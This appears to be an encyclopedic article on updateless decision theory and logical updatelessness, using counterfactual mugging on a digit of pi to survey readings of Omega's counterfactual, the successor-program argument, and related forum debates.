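# Logical updatelessness and counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi

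## What does it mean to be updateless, and what is a logical coin?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when the results of its choice depend on things it does not know. In the standard account, the agent starts with a prior, which is the set of probabilities it holds before seeing any evidence. It revises these probabilities as evidence comes in, then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by the revised probabilities. In updateless decision theory, the agent instead chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make. It picks the policy that is best according to its prior and follows it whatever it later learns, without revising its probabilities.

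Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, set out the first version of updateless decision theory. Much of the later work comes from the same forum and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers wanted a decision theory that a self-modifying program would have no reason to abandon. Logical updatelessness is a proposal to extend updatelessness from facts an agent observes to facts it computes, such as a digit of pi. Nobody has yet fully shown how an agent could be logically updateless.

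### Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging

The subject grew out of a puzzle about prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the physicist William Newcomb devised it and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box or both. A reliable predictor, called Omega in the forum literature, has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, the opaque box is empty.

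Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. The money is already in place, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and is certain to get $1,000 more than the opaque box alone would give. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect on learning that they took it. If Omega is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 by this measure and taking both is worth $11,000.

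In Newcomb's problem, the agent does not know what the opaque box holds. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) removes that uncertainty. Omega tosses a fair coin, it lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Omega explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would hand over $100 on tails. Omega is honest and can work out what the agent would do in a case that never arises. The game happens once, and the agent hears of it only after the toss, too late to sign any contract. Nesov even asks the reader to suppose that the coin was bound to land tails, so that no other copy of the agent is collecting the winnings.

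| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected value before the toss | Value once the agent has seen tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

People agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which of the last two columns should govern the choice. In the comments under Nesov's post, one reader asks what it would be like to get the other visit, in which Omega explains that it would have paid $10,000 but foresaw a refusal. The reader argues that anyone would then wish to be the sort of person who pays, and that the only way to be that person is to pay when the time comes. Another reader answers that the coin has already landed, so there is no longer an even chance of $10,000, and there will be no second round.

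The structure of counterfactual mugging can arise without a figure as fanciful as Omega. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give a card game that they regard as equivalent. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, p is 0 and she loses nothing on that draw. But Bob reasons well about Alice, so if she is disposed to show low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a full dollar whenever she draws high. Showing low cards therefore loses her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. To get this better average, Alice has to hide low cards too, accepting a 25-cent loss she could avoid in order to lose less in the case where she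 draws high.

### The updateless rule

Write p for the agent's prior, u for its utility, π for a policy, and E for an average taken with the probabilities in p. In essentially the form used by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, the updateless rule is

π* = argmax over π of E[ u | the agent follows π ]

where "argmax" picks out the option that makes the quantity after it largest. An agent that updates first takes its observation o as given and solves a smaller problem:

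a* = argmax over a of E[ u | o, and the agent does a ]

In the mugging, o is "the coin landed tails and Omega wants $100". Conditioning on o removes every world in which the coin landed heads, and those are the only worlds where the agent can receive the $10,000. The updateless agent keeps them in the sum at their original weight of one half. It calculates an expected value of $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing, so it pays.

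An updateless agent still uses its observations. Its policy can assign different actions to different observations, so the agent needs to know what it has observed to know which action to take. But it does not use its observations to reweigh the possible worlds. Usually this makes no difference, because the best policy is to do whatever looks best in each situation. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that when selecting a policy and conditioning on observations lead to different choices, selecting a policy does better, because a policy selector can always imitate an agent that conditions on its observations, but not vice versa.

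Dai treats the world as a program that calls the agent's algorithm as a subroutine. With heads and tails assigned as in Nesov's version, the program calls the algorithm on tails and deducts $100 if the output is "pay". On heads, it runs Omega's predictor, which examines the same algorithm and releases $10,000 if the output on tails would have been "pay". The algorithm's output on tails therefore determines what happens on both branches, and the agent picks the output with the highest average payoff across them.

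Dai's first version used the prior but chose an action for each observation separately, which turned out to be a mistake. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press wiped in between. Pressing green both times earns $10, red both times earns $5, and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent is told that this is its second try and thinks it more than two-thirds likely that it pressed red the first time, it will press red again. In 2010 Dai changed the rule so that the agent optimises the whole policy together, and it then presses green both times. The mugging involves only one choice, so both versions pay.

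The rule's recommendation does depend heavily on the prior. A commenter under Nesov's post invented a rival predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents that would have refused Omega. Let p now be the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. Paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. An updating agent would disregard No-mega once Omega appeared, but an updateless agent cannot, because No-mega's reward depends on how the agent would respond to Omega. Few people would assign No-mega a prior probability that high, so the objection has little effect on the original case. It does show that the rule recommends paying only given a suitable prior, and with a fair coin everyone happens to agree on the prior.

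### Reflective consistency

An agent is reflectively consistent if, given a fair problem, it does not want to replace its own decision procedure. Causal and evidential decision theorists fail this test in counterfactual mugging. If warned early enough, they will look for a way to bind themselves. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega. Under this contract, paying $100 costs less than refusing, even for an agent that updates. But an agent that enters such a contract is trying to stop its later self from choosing as it otherwise would.

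The latest point at which an agent will commit to paying depends on its decision theory. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* considers the case where Omega predicts by scanning the agent and running the copy. A causal decision theorist will commit to paying before the scan, since the copy will inherit the commitment. After the scan it refuses, even if nobody has seen the coin yet, because nothing it does can now alter the copy. An evidential decision theorist will still commit after the scan, because it treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy does. It refuses only once it sees tails.

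Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal decision theorist free to edit its own code would only partly repair itself. It would adopt a procedure that does well against any prediction made after the rewrite. But it would see no gain in changing how it acts against a predictor who had copied its code the day before, so it would keep losing to that predictor.

Demski and colleagues prove a small theorem that an updateless agent in a fair environment never strictly prefers to modify itself. A fair environment may punish an agent for what it does, such as walking east, but not for how it is written, such as in C++ rather than Python. Formally, two policies that lead to the same outward behaviour must have the same expected utility. For any policy that involves self-modification, some policy without it produces the same behaviour and so has the same expected utility. Demski and colleagues are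 not very satisfied with this result, because the agent avoids conflict with its later self only by settling every choice in one enormous calculation at the start, which no realistic agent could do.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that wanting to commit to an act beforehand is no reason to do it later. He grants that someone who can bind themselves to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, before the prediction, should do so. But he thinks binding turns the later self into an automaton carrying out a plan, while an agent that is still free to choose has its own information and its own decision to make. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he also denies that an act must be rational if people disposed to it end up richer. He holds that if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the million is visible, the rational choice is to take both, although most people who reason that way will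 find only $1,000 in the boxes.

This seems a fair point about the word "rational", but it has less force against someone deciding what kind of agent to build. Even a designer who accepts causal decision theory should build a machine that pays, as long as they finish it before Omega makes its prediction. Most of the literature on updatelessness is about the designer's question.

### Logical uncertainty and the logical coin

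So far the missing fact has been about the world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an observer who knows a computer's full program but may still be unsure of its output. The input may depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see, in which case no amount of thinking will settle the question. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, which the observer could work out by thinking alone but has not yet done.

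The latter kind is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, due to limited computation. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent could have a complete and correct mathematical description of its universe and still be unsure of most of what the description implies. Dai's theory faced this problem from the start, because an agent usually cannot finish tracing the effects of its own output through a complicated program. He assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would somehow supply probabilities, and called this an open problem.

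Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow an agent to be uncertain about a digit of pi. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then φ follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. By the laws of probability, if A implies B then B is at least as probable as A, so the agent must be as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The same applies to every other truth of arithmetic that a long enough calculation would reveal. This idealisation, in which an agent is certain of every logical consequence of its beliefs, is called logical omniscience. It does little harm in a problem about dice, but it removes the uncertainty that a problem about digits of pi depends on.

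Reasoners who don't know every mathematical truth can assign useful probabilities to a distant digit of pi. A sensible person with no shortcut for computing the digit gives about a 10% chance that it is a 7 and a 50% chance that it is even, because such claims hold about that often. Garrabrant and colleagues consider matching these frequencies part of good reasoning under logical uncertainty, and their logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, arrives at such figures.

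A logical coin is a mathematical fact used in place of a coin toss, such as the parity of a distant digit of pi. Mathematics fixes the answer, but the agent has not yet computed it. Whether a fact qualifies therefore depends on what the agent knows and can compute. The first decimal digit of pi is 1, so its parity is not a coin for anyone who knows this. The parity of the millionth digit is a coin for someone calculating by hand, but someone with a laptop can soon compute it. The googolth digit, number 10^100, will probably remain a coin for everybody. A digit stops being a coin for an agent once the agent runs a program that computes it, even if nothing else has changed.

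After a physical coin lands tails, an agent can still describe, without contradiction, a world in which it landed heads. After the agent computes that a digit of pi is even, "the digit is odd" is a contradiction, just as "2 + 2 = 5" is, and only takes longer to refute. Even before the calculation, reasoning freely from the false parity causes problems, as the Alignment Forum's entry on *Logical Uncertainty* shows. One of the two parities of the googolth digit is false, and in classical logic the false one implies every statement, including that the agent will win $1 billion. An agent that gives that parity a probability of one half and accepts whatever follows from it should value its prospects at $500 million or more.

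Logical updatelessness would mean choosing a policy by the probabilities one had before doing the calculation, and keeping to it afterwards. Vladimir Slepnev's 2012 post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* shows how odd that is. Suppose Omega replaces its coin with the millionth digit of pi and asks for the $100 if the digit is even. A programmer who today thinks the digit is equally likely to be odd or even will want to write a program that pays, because the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it did before the coin toss. The program will run later, on a faster machine, with a proof that the digit is even. It will then be giving up $100 because of a fact as certain as 2 + 2 = 4.

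## What exactly does Omega ask when the coin is a digit of pi?

With a physical coin, Omega's question is clear. "The coin landed tails" is one of the inputs the agent's program can receive, so Omega can run the program on that input however the coin actually landed. The question is harder to interpret for a digit of pi, because an agent that can calculate the digit doesn't need to receive it as an input. If the digit is odd, the agent can work that out, so it is unclear what Omega means by asking what the agent would do if the digit were even. People have read the question in several ways, and the best policy depends on the reading.

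### Nesov's surgery

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009), the sequel to the post that introduced the mugging, Omega says it has just found that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. Omega asks for $100 because 8 is even. The offer is otherwise the same as with the coin, with an odd digit in place of heads. Nesov wants to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed the other way but a logical truth could not have been different.

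To show what Omega has to calculate, Nesov moves on one place, to the 10,001st digit, which is 5. This digit is odd, so Omega may owe the agent $10,000, and it needs to know whether the agent would have paid on an even digit. Suppose the agent's program contains this rule:

`if Is_Odd(Pi(n)) then give $100`

Here Pi(n) calculates the nth digit of pi, and Is_Odd checks whether a number is odd. An agent with this rule pays only when the digit is odd, so Omega should not reward it. But if Omega runs the program with n = 10,001, Pi returns 5, Is_Odd returns "true", and the program pays $100. Omega then knows what the agent does when the digit is odd, but it needs to know what the agent would do if the digit were even. No faithful run of the program can show that, because the digit is odd.

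So before running the program, Omega replaces the expression Is_Odd(Pi(n)), which would normally evaluate to "true", with "false". The rule becomes "if false then give $100". The edited program gives nothing, so Omega keeps its $10,000. An agent with the opposite rule, which pays whenever the digit is not odd, gives nothing in an ordinary run on the 10,001st digit. After Omega's edit it gives the $100, so in reality it receives the $10,000.

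Nesov calls the edit "surgery" and says that people do the same thing when they imagine a coin landing differently. They replace "heads" with "tails" in the agent's state of mind and see what it does next. Surgery also avoids the problem that a false statement about pi implies every other statement. When a reader asked about an agent that pays if it can prove a contradiction, the answer was that Omega's edit puts no contradiction into the code. Omega deletes the call to Pi(10000) and writes 7 in its place, without changing what Pi(10000) evaluates to, so the result is a valid program that differs slightly from the original.

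Nesov admits one difference between the coin and the digit. The result of a coin toss enters the program at a single, marked place, but the parity of a digit might not appear as a separate expression, for example if the program were written in obfuscated machine code. He answers that the meaning of the question determines which part to edit, because asking what an agent would do if the digit were even means asking about whatever part of the agent works out the parity. This explains what the edit should change, but it doesn't give Omega a method for finding that part in an unfamiliar program.

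### Does the question have an answer?

In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether the agent should still pay if Omega replaced "the 10,000th digit of pi" with "the 10,000th positive integer" or "0". If not, someone needs to explain what is special about the digit, and if so, how to work out what an agent would do if 0 were odd.

On further thought, Dai concluded that there is no objective answer even for the digit. An agent's source code determines what it does on any given input, but not what it would do if the 10,001st digit of pi were even. So whatever Omega computes will be more or less arbitrary and depend on the details of Omega's code.

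Another question in the thread shows the difficulty more clearly: what is 13 × 3 if 3 × 3 is 8? Someone doing long multiplication in decimal would write down 8 for 3 × 3, put a 3 in front of it and get 38. But a machine that multiplies in binary would add 13 to a shifted copy of 13 and get 39, because it never uses the value of 3 × 3. The two methods agree on every real multiplication problem but not on this one. Nesov responded by asking "Which 3*3?" He thinks the question has a meaning only if the fact has a definite location in the system doing the multiplying.

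Dai argued that if an agent knew Omega's source code and the reward were large enough, the agent would rewrite itself in whatever way made Omega's calculation come out in its favour. Dai concluded that no decision procedure passes a test of reflective consistency that includes problems like this one.

One response is to call the problem unfair, meaning that it rewards an agent for how it is written and not for what it does. For example, two programs could both pay exactly when the digit is even. The first calculates the digit once. The second calculates it twice, by different formulas, and pays only if both results are even. They behave identically on every digit of pi. But if Omega's surgery changes only one of the second program's calculations, the two can earn different amounts. On the 10,001st digit, the first program pays after surgery and earns $10,000. The second gets one even result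 and one odd result, refuses, and earns nothing. By the usual definition of a fair problem, losing money this way does not show a fault in the agent's decision theory.

Nesov replied that the cases differ in degree. The easiest case is a fact the agent observes, since anyone can point to where it enters. The 10,000th digit is one step harder, but it is independent of most of what the agent knows. Everything the agent knows about the digit comes from one procedure, so Omega can vary that procedure and watch the effects. Whether 1 is even affects far more of the agent's thinking, and the surgery needed to change it would be difficult and not at all obvious. Nesov still expected the idea to extend that far. He conceded that much depends on how Omega interprets the question, though he thought the thought experiment mostly specified this.

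His reply works for a program as simple as his example, which has only one place to cut. But if the answer depends on where a fact is located inside the program, two programs that always behave alike can get different answers, which is most of what Dai claimed.

### Four readings, and an agent that checks

We can compare the possible readings by applying each to an agent that can calculate the digit itself. When Omega says that the digit is even and asks for $100, this agent does the calculation before answering. It could pay regardless of the result, or pay only if the result contradicts Omega. The reason to pay after a contradiction is that Omega is honest when it really asks for money, so the agent must be inside one of Omega's calculations, where paying costs nothing and could earn the real agent $10,000.

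**The agent is told a value.** Dai noted that his objection doesn't apply if Omega only works out what the agent would do on being told that the digit is even. That question has an objective answer, which Omega can find by running the agent's code on that input. But if the digit is really odd, the simulated agent is told "even", does the calculation and gets an odd number. A policy of paying only when the calculation contradicts what the agent was told then earns $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses nothing if it is even. If the two are equally likely, this policy is worth $5,000 on average, $50 more than always paying, and the agent no longer has to give up money for the sake of a world it knows is impossible.

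A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* concluded that the logical version is not well defined if the agent verifies the digit. Omega would need to know what the agent would do after verifying that an odd digit is even, but a working verification would show that it is odd. Omega could ask instead what the agent would do if its verification malfunctioned, but the agent would then have to doubt its own mental faculties.

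**Omega edits the agent's code.** If the edit reaches every part of the agent that calculates the digit, including the part that checks, the simulated agent gets "even", finds that Omega was right, and sees exactly what a real agent sees when the digit is even. Dai suggested that this version may be about uncertainty over one's own source code. An agent whose calculation comes out "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or whether it is odd and Omega has altered the calculation, so it should act as if it doesn't know, and pay. The agent can still believe that a logical truth could not have been otherwise, because it is only unsure whether the digit is even or odd.

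The agent can notice the surgery if it misses something. One proposal has the agent run an isolated theorem prover that connects the digit to as many other mathematical facts as possible. If the prover found a contradiction, the agent would conclude that Omega had tampered with it, and pay. Otherwise it would refuse. The person who proposed this did not expect simply recalculating the digit to be enough, because Omega would edit that calculation first.

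Nesov offered another interpretation, in which the position of the digit is random. Omega might have picked 10,000 or 10,001, and this choice serves as the coin toss. If Omega picked 10,001, it predicts the agent by running the program with n set to 10,000 and nothing else changed. Pi(10000) is 8, so the simulated agent will find that the digit is even, however carefully it checks. The simulation doesn't require any mathematical statement to have a different truth value. But this makes the problem easier than intended, because the agent is now uncertain about which number Omega picked. That is a fact about the world, and ordinary updatelessness already covers such uncertainty.

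Another suggestion, from the comments under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, is that Omega accepts either "if the digit is even, the agent pays" or "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", whichever has the shorter proof. If the millionth digit is odd, both statements are provable because the premise is false, but the proofs may differ greatly in length. If the agent's code says to pay on an even digit, proving that it pays takes a few lines, while proving that it refuses requires calculating the digit to refute the premise. Slepnev later built a formal model of the mugging on this idea.

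Another commenter asked why an agent should lose money just because someone finds a very short proof of the digit's parity. The reply was that a logical coin may have to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. If the coin were as easy as "1 ≠ 1", even an agent planning ahead would already have known the result and had no reason to commit itself. This partially answers Dai's question about 0, since the parity of 0 has a shorter proof than almost any fact about what an agent would do.

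Checking the digit makes little difference under the rule, provided that the agent's checking procedure is easy to prove correct. "The digit is even" and "the procedure calculates the digit correctly" together imply, in one step, that the check comes out even. If the procedure is so obscure that proving it correct takes longer than running it, the shortest proof may involve calculating the actual digit, and the rule could give either answer.

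The table gives the value of each policy before anyone knows the digit, at even odds and with Nesov's sums.

| What Omega does if the digit is really odd | Result of the agent's check in Omega's calculation | Always pay | Pay only if the check contradicts Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a copy of the agent that the digit is even | Odd | $4,950 | $5,000 |
| Edits the code, including the check | Even | $4,950 | $0 |
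| Edits the code but misses the check | Odd | $4,950 | $5,000 |
| Substitutes the index of an even digit | Even | $4,950 | $0 |
| Takes the shorter proof, with a check that is easy to prove correct | Even | $4,950 | $0 |

Always paying is worth the same under every reading. It is the best policy when the check can't distinguish Omega's calculation from reality, and only slightly worse than the alternative when it can. So an agent that is unsure what Omega does should pay unless it is more than 99% confident that its check would reveal when it is in the counterfactual, because then the $50 it saves by refusing real requests outweighs the risk of losing the $10,000.

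In April 2025, people on LessWrong were still arguing about which reading is right. One participant saw nothing confusing and said that the agent should obviously pay if Omega edits the agent's knowledge of the digit and everything that depends on it, or if Omega tells the agent a wrong value that the agent doesn't check. Another asked for an algorithm that would turn an arbitrary mind into a causal graph that Omega could edit this way, and suggested trying it on something simple, such as the small language model GPT-2. This second participant suspected that there is no unique or elegant way to do it. If every method is a messy set of heuristics, an agent has to consider whether it could trick Omega's method, or whether it would be worth rewriting itself into a form the method can handle.

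The first participant agreed that the answer depends on what exactly Omega does, but had no formal version of the problem. They suggested treating the agent's current mathematical beliefs as one of its inputs, so that Omega could change them as it would change a report about a coin. They also proposed that the agent should update on everything up to the point where the real and imagined cases diverge, and on nothing after it. If Omega says that it is about to look up a digit for the first time, that point comes when it reads out the result. If Omega would make the agent remember that pi had always begun 3.15, the agent would have to stop updating much earlier. A third participant thought that the problem makes sense but probably can't be formalised, and that some subjectivity is inevitable. Dai and Nesov had reached much the same position in 2009.

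### How did Omega choose the digit?

All of these calculations assume that the digit was equally likely to be odd or even. That is part of the setup with a fair coin, but anyone can look up a digit of pi. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* pointed out that Omega might already have known the 10,000th digit. It could then approach people only about even digits and take $100 from every reliable payer without risking $10,000. Nesov answered that Omega's decision to play doesn't depend on whether the digit is odd or even, because Omega isn't trying to win and is only carrying out the thought experiment.

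If the agent can't take this for granted, it needs a probability q that Omega's way of choosing would produce an even digit. With Nesov's stakes, paying is then worth 10,000 × (1 − q) − 100 × q, which is positive when q is below about 0.99. So the agent should refuse only if it is almost certain that Omega rigged the choice.

With less generous stakes, whether the agent should pay can depend on how Omega chose the digit. One variant uses the first digit of 2^(2^(2^(2^2))), a number with nearly 20,000 digits that begins with a 2. Omega asks for $10 if the first digit is even, and pays $9 if it is odd and the agent would have paid on an even one. At even odds, paying loses 50 cents on average. But under Benford's law, small first digits are more common than large ones in numbers like this, and the chance of an even first digit is only about 39%. Paying then gains about $1.57 on average. An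 agent that thinks Omega might just as easily have picked a digit of pi should combine the two probabilities and refuse if the resulting chance of an even digit is above 47%.

A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* thought this showed a real difference between the two kinds of coin. A physical toss cuts any link between what Omega wants and how the coin lands, but a digit doesn't, so the agent can't ignore how Omega works. The commenter suggested that Omega toss a physical coin to decide whether an odd or even digit will count against the agent. The odds are then even whatever the digit is, and nobody can use the game to drain money from a reliable payer. The commenter was willing to pay then even if the mathematical fact were as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. But this repair has the same drawback as the random index, because the uncertainty now comes from a coin toss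 and the digit adds nothing.

### A version in which nobody edits anything

In 2018, a sceptic on the Alignment Forum argued that logical muggings depend on Omega feeding the agent false results, and that the mathematically impossible worlds they appeal to don't exist. A commenter replied with a version in which Omega doesn't deceive anyone or edit anything. It relies on people later being able to calculate things they can't calculate now.

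The coin is the parity of the 10^10th digit of pi. At an early time, everyone has 10^5 steps of computation, which the commenter stipulates is too few to learn anything about the parity. At a later time, everyone has 10^100 steps, which is more than enough to compute it.

1. At the early time, Omega fixes a number p, its probability that the agent will later pay $1, given that the digit is odd.
2. At the later time, everyone calculates the digit.
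3. If the digit is even, Omega tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability p, and pays the agent $10 on heads.
4. If the digit is odd, the agent may pay Omega $1 or refuse.

Suppose that the agent's policy is to pay with probability x if the digit is odd, and that Omega forecasts this correctly, so that p = x. From the early time, the agent expects

½ × 10 × x − ½ × 1 × x = 4.5 × x

dollars. An agent that reliably pays can expect $4.50, and one that always refuses can expect nothing. The best policy at the early time is therefore to pay. When the time comes to pay, though, the agent has calculated the digit and knows that it is odd. It also knows that mathematics ruled out the $10 from the start, and that refusing would save it a dollar.

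When Omega fixes p, neither parity is known to be false, so "given that the digit is odd" is an ordinary condition on an open question. Omega therefore never has to ask what the agent would do if a known truth were false. Checking the digit doesn't help the agent either, because it faces the choice only if the digit is odd, and its calculation will confirm that. An agent that paid only if it found a contradiction would never pay, and Omega would set p to zero.

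The commenter gives two reasons why Omega might choose p this way. It could be a logical inductor, or a causal decision theorist whose utility depends on forecasting well. For example, suppose that when the digit is odd, Omega incurs a penalty of (1 − p)² if the agent pays and p² if it refuses. Omega then minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its honest probability. There is no penalty if the digit is even, because the agent makes no choice to compare with the forecast.

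Some of Dai's objection still applies. If the digit is even, nothing ever happens that could show Omega's p to be wrong, and an Omega that reasons badly might have chosen almost any number. But a bad forecaster would also spoil Newcomb's problem and the original mugging. The problem specific to the logical coin was that Omega had to decide which parts of an agent's mathematics to falsify, and in this version it doesn't have to falsify any. This version does require Omega to fix p before it can calculate the digit, and the agent to choose its policy while it is still uncertain about the digit.

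## Why would an agent pay once it knows the digit?

Before anyone can calculate the digit, an agent has an obvious reason to want a policy of paying. The reason to keep that policy is less obvious after the calculation, when the agent knows the digit is even and paying will only cost it $100. The main argument for paying is based on what an agent would build if it had to leave the decision to a more powerful successor.

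### The successor program

Slepnev gave this argument in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* and set out the steps in a comment under *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012). An AI has to write a program, P, that will later face counterfactual mugging on the millionth digit of pi. The AI receives P's winnings and bears its losses. The AI is too weak to calculate the digit, but P will have enough computing power to do so. Suppose that P is on the losing side if the digit is even. The argument then goes as follows.

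1. A good decision theory always does what it would have committed to in advance.
2. Committing in advance amounts to writing a successor that will carry out the commitment.
3. The only thing that matters about P is whether it pays when Omega asks, so the AI has to supply a single bit.
4. Setting the bit to "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
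5. An AI that gives each parity a probability of one half values this bet at $4,950, so it accepts.
6. P will therefore pay, even with a proof in hand that the digit is even. By step 1, an AI that never wrote a successor, but became powerful enough to calculate the digit itself, should pay too.

Step 5 works only if the AI is willing to bet on digits of pi. Slepnev allowed that the argument might only show that it is weird to represent logical uncertainty with probabilities. But an AI that refused to use probabilities this way would have to turn down bets like this one, where it risks $100 to win $10,000 on a digit it has no reason to think is even.

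A commenter objected to step 3, arguing that P doesn't have to give a fixed answer because the AI could tell it to calculate the digit and act on the result. Slepnev at first thought this refuted his argument, then changed his mind. As another commenter noted, Omega only asks P for money if the digit is even, so "pay if the digit is even" and "pay" are the same instruction. The objector accepted that the AI had only one bit to set, pay or refuse, but then argued for "refuse", because P will know as soon as it is asked that the prize was never available. This seems to confuse two points in time. P will know that when it is asked, but the AI sets the bit earlier, when it doesn't know whether the digit is even or odd.

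Step 1 is the weakest. One reader asked for a proof that doing what you would have committed to is always at least as good as the alternatives, but no such proof exists, because a world could punish agents for behaving that way. Another reader thought the principle was obviously true but hard to formalise.

Most of the argument doesn't need step 1. A comment under *Two Types of Updatelessness* (Demski, 2018) points out that, under ordinary expected utility theory, an agent should accept an offer today to be turned into one that pays tomorrow. But this only covers agents that foresee the mugging before they know the digit. According to LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging, people generally agree that an agent should commit to paying if it gets the chance, and disagree only about an agent that never got the chance. For that agent, step 1 states the answer without justifying it. Slepnev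 thought an updateless treatment of logical uncertainty was very likely right for deciding what kind of AI to write, but that Dai was asking the much harder question of which decision theory to follow oneself.

### The paperclip and staple maximisers

Dai's own problem, which prompted Slepnev's argument, replaces Omega's reward with a trade between two agents. One agent cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe, and the other only about the number of staples. Omega tells the paperclip maximiser that it calculated the millionth digit of pi and found it odd. It therefore made a universe that can produce 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples, and put the paperclip maximiser in control. If the digit had been even, the universe could have produced 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples, and the staple maximiser would have been in control. The paperclip maximiser checks the calculation and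 also gets an odd digit.

The staple maximiser then arrives and asks for the universe. It argues that before either agent knew the digit, both would have agreed that whichever one ended up controlling the universe should hand it to the other.

| Policy of both agents | If the digit is odd | If the digit is even | Expected paperclips at even odds | Expected staples at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
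| Keep control | 10^10 paperclips | 10^10 staples | 5 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^9 |
| Hand over control | 10^20 staples | 10^20 paperclips | 5 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^19 |

Before they know the digit, handing over is ten billion times better for each agent. Once the paperclip maximiser knows the digit is odd, handing over means giving up 10^10 paperclips and getting none. The deal also depends on the staple maximiser being an agent that would have handed over if the digit were even. One reader took the problem to imply this, since trading with an unknown algorithm would be pointless.

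Dai found both answers troubling. If the staple maximiser is right, the paperclip maximiser might also have to honour deals it would have made without knowing the first digit of pi, or without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2, and it is unclear where to stop. If the staple maximiser is wrong, perhaps the two agents shouldn't agree to swap even before they know the digit.

One commenter suggested that an agent should decide using what was known when someone could first make a general commitment, which for an AI is when its programmers write it. Programmers who know the first digit of pi but not the millionth should commit the AI to pay when the bet is on the millionth digit, but not when it is on the first. This limits how much knowledge the agent must disregard, since no programmer is unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2. Oddly, though, two equally capable AIs could treat the same digit differently because one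 had better-informed programmers.

Another commenter thought the paperclip maximiser should keep everything, because both agents know the digit and can use it in any deal, and the staple maximiser has nothing to offer in a universe where the digit is odd. Dai asked what this agent would do if Omega had explained the setup earlier, before it could calculate the digit, and had offered to replace it with an agent that would hand over control. Refusing would mean preferring a half chance of 10^10 paperclips to a half chance of 10^20. The commenter then noticed that learning the digit lowers the expected result whichever way the digit turns out, changed their mind several times, and said they no longer knew the right decision. Dai said he was similarly unsure.

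Dai also gave a more realistic example, in which two people are building an AI together and want different things from it. They don't know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it could serve each person's goals, and much of this depends on logical facts they can't yet work out. If they agree now on how much weight each person's goals should get, the AI will probably find later that the weights were wrong. They could instead have the AI set the weights by a bargaining formula once it knows more. But by then it may be clear whose goals the AI can serve more efficiently, and the person in the better position would lose from a deal that both would have welcomed earlier.

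### Weak agents, strong agents and plain bets

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (Slepnev, 2013) compares a "stupid" agent, which can't calculate the digit, with a "smart" agent, to which the digit is as obvious as 1 = 1. For the stupid agent, the parity is like a coin toss, so it should pay for the usual updateless reasons. To the smart agent, paying looks like giving away $100 for nothing, so it should refuse. But if the stupid agent has to write a smart agent, it will write one that pays. A smart agent that refuses is therefore reflectively inconsistent in a sense, because its less capable designer would have wanted it to pay.

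Slepnev requires the agent to handle a plain bet as well as the mugging, which rules out the easy solution of writing an agent that never calculates the digit. In the plain bet, the agent guesses the digit's parity, gaining $100 if it is right and losing $100 if it is wrong. An agent that guesses blindly breaks even on average, but one that calculates the digit first is certain to win $100. The designer can see this without knowing the digit, and so will want the agent to do the calculation. The designer therefore needs a successor that uses the digit in the plain bet but, in the mugging, gives the same answer it would have given without it.

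An agent can consistently use its knowledge of the digit in the plain bet and still pay in the mugging. In the plain bet, its result on an odd digit depends only on what it does when the digit is odd, so it loses nothing by guessing the digit's actual parity. In the mugging, it receives $10,000 on an odd digit only if it would pay $100 on an even one. Refusing to pay on an even digit saves $100 in that case but forfeits $10,000 in the odd case.

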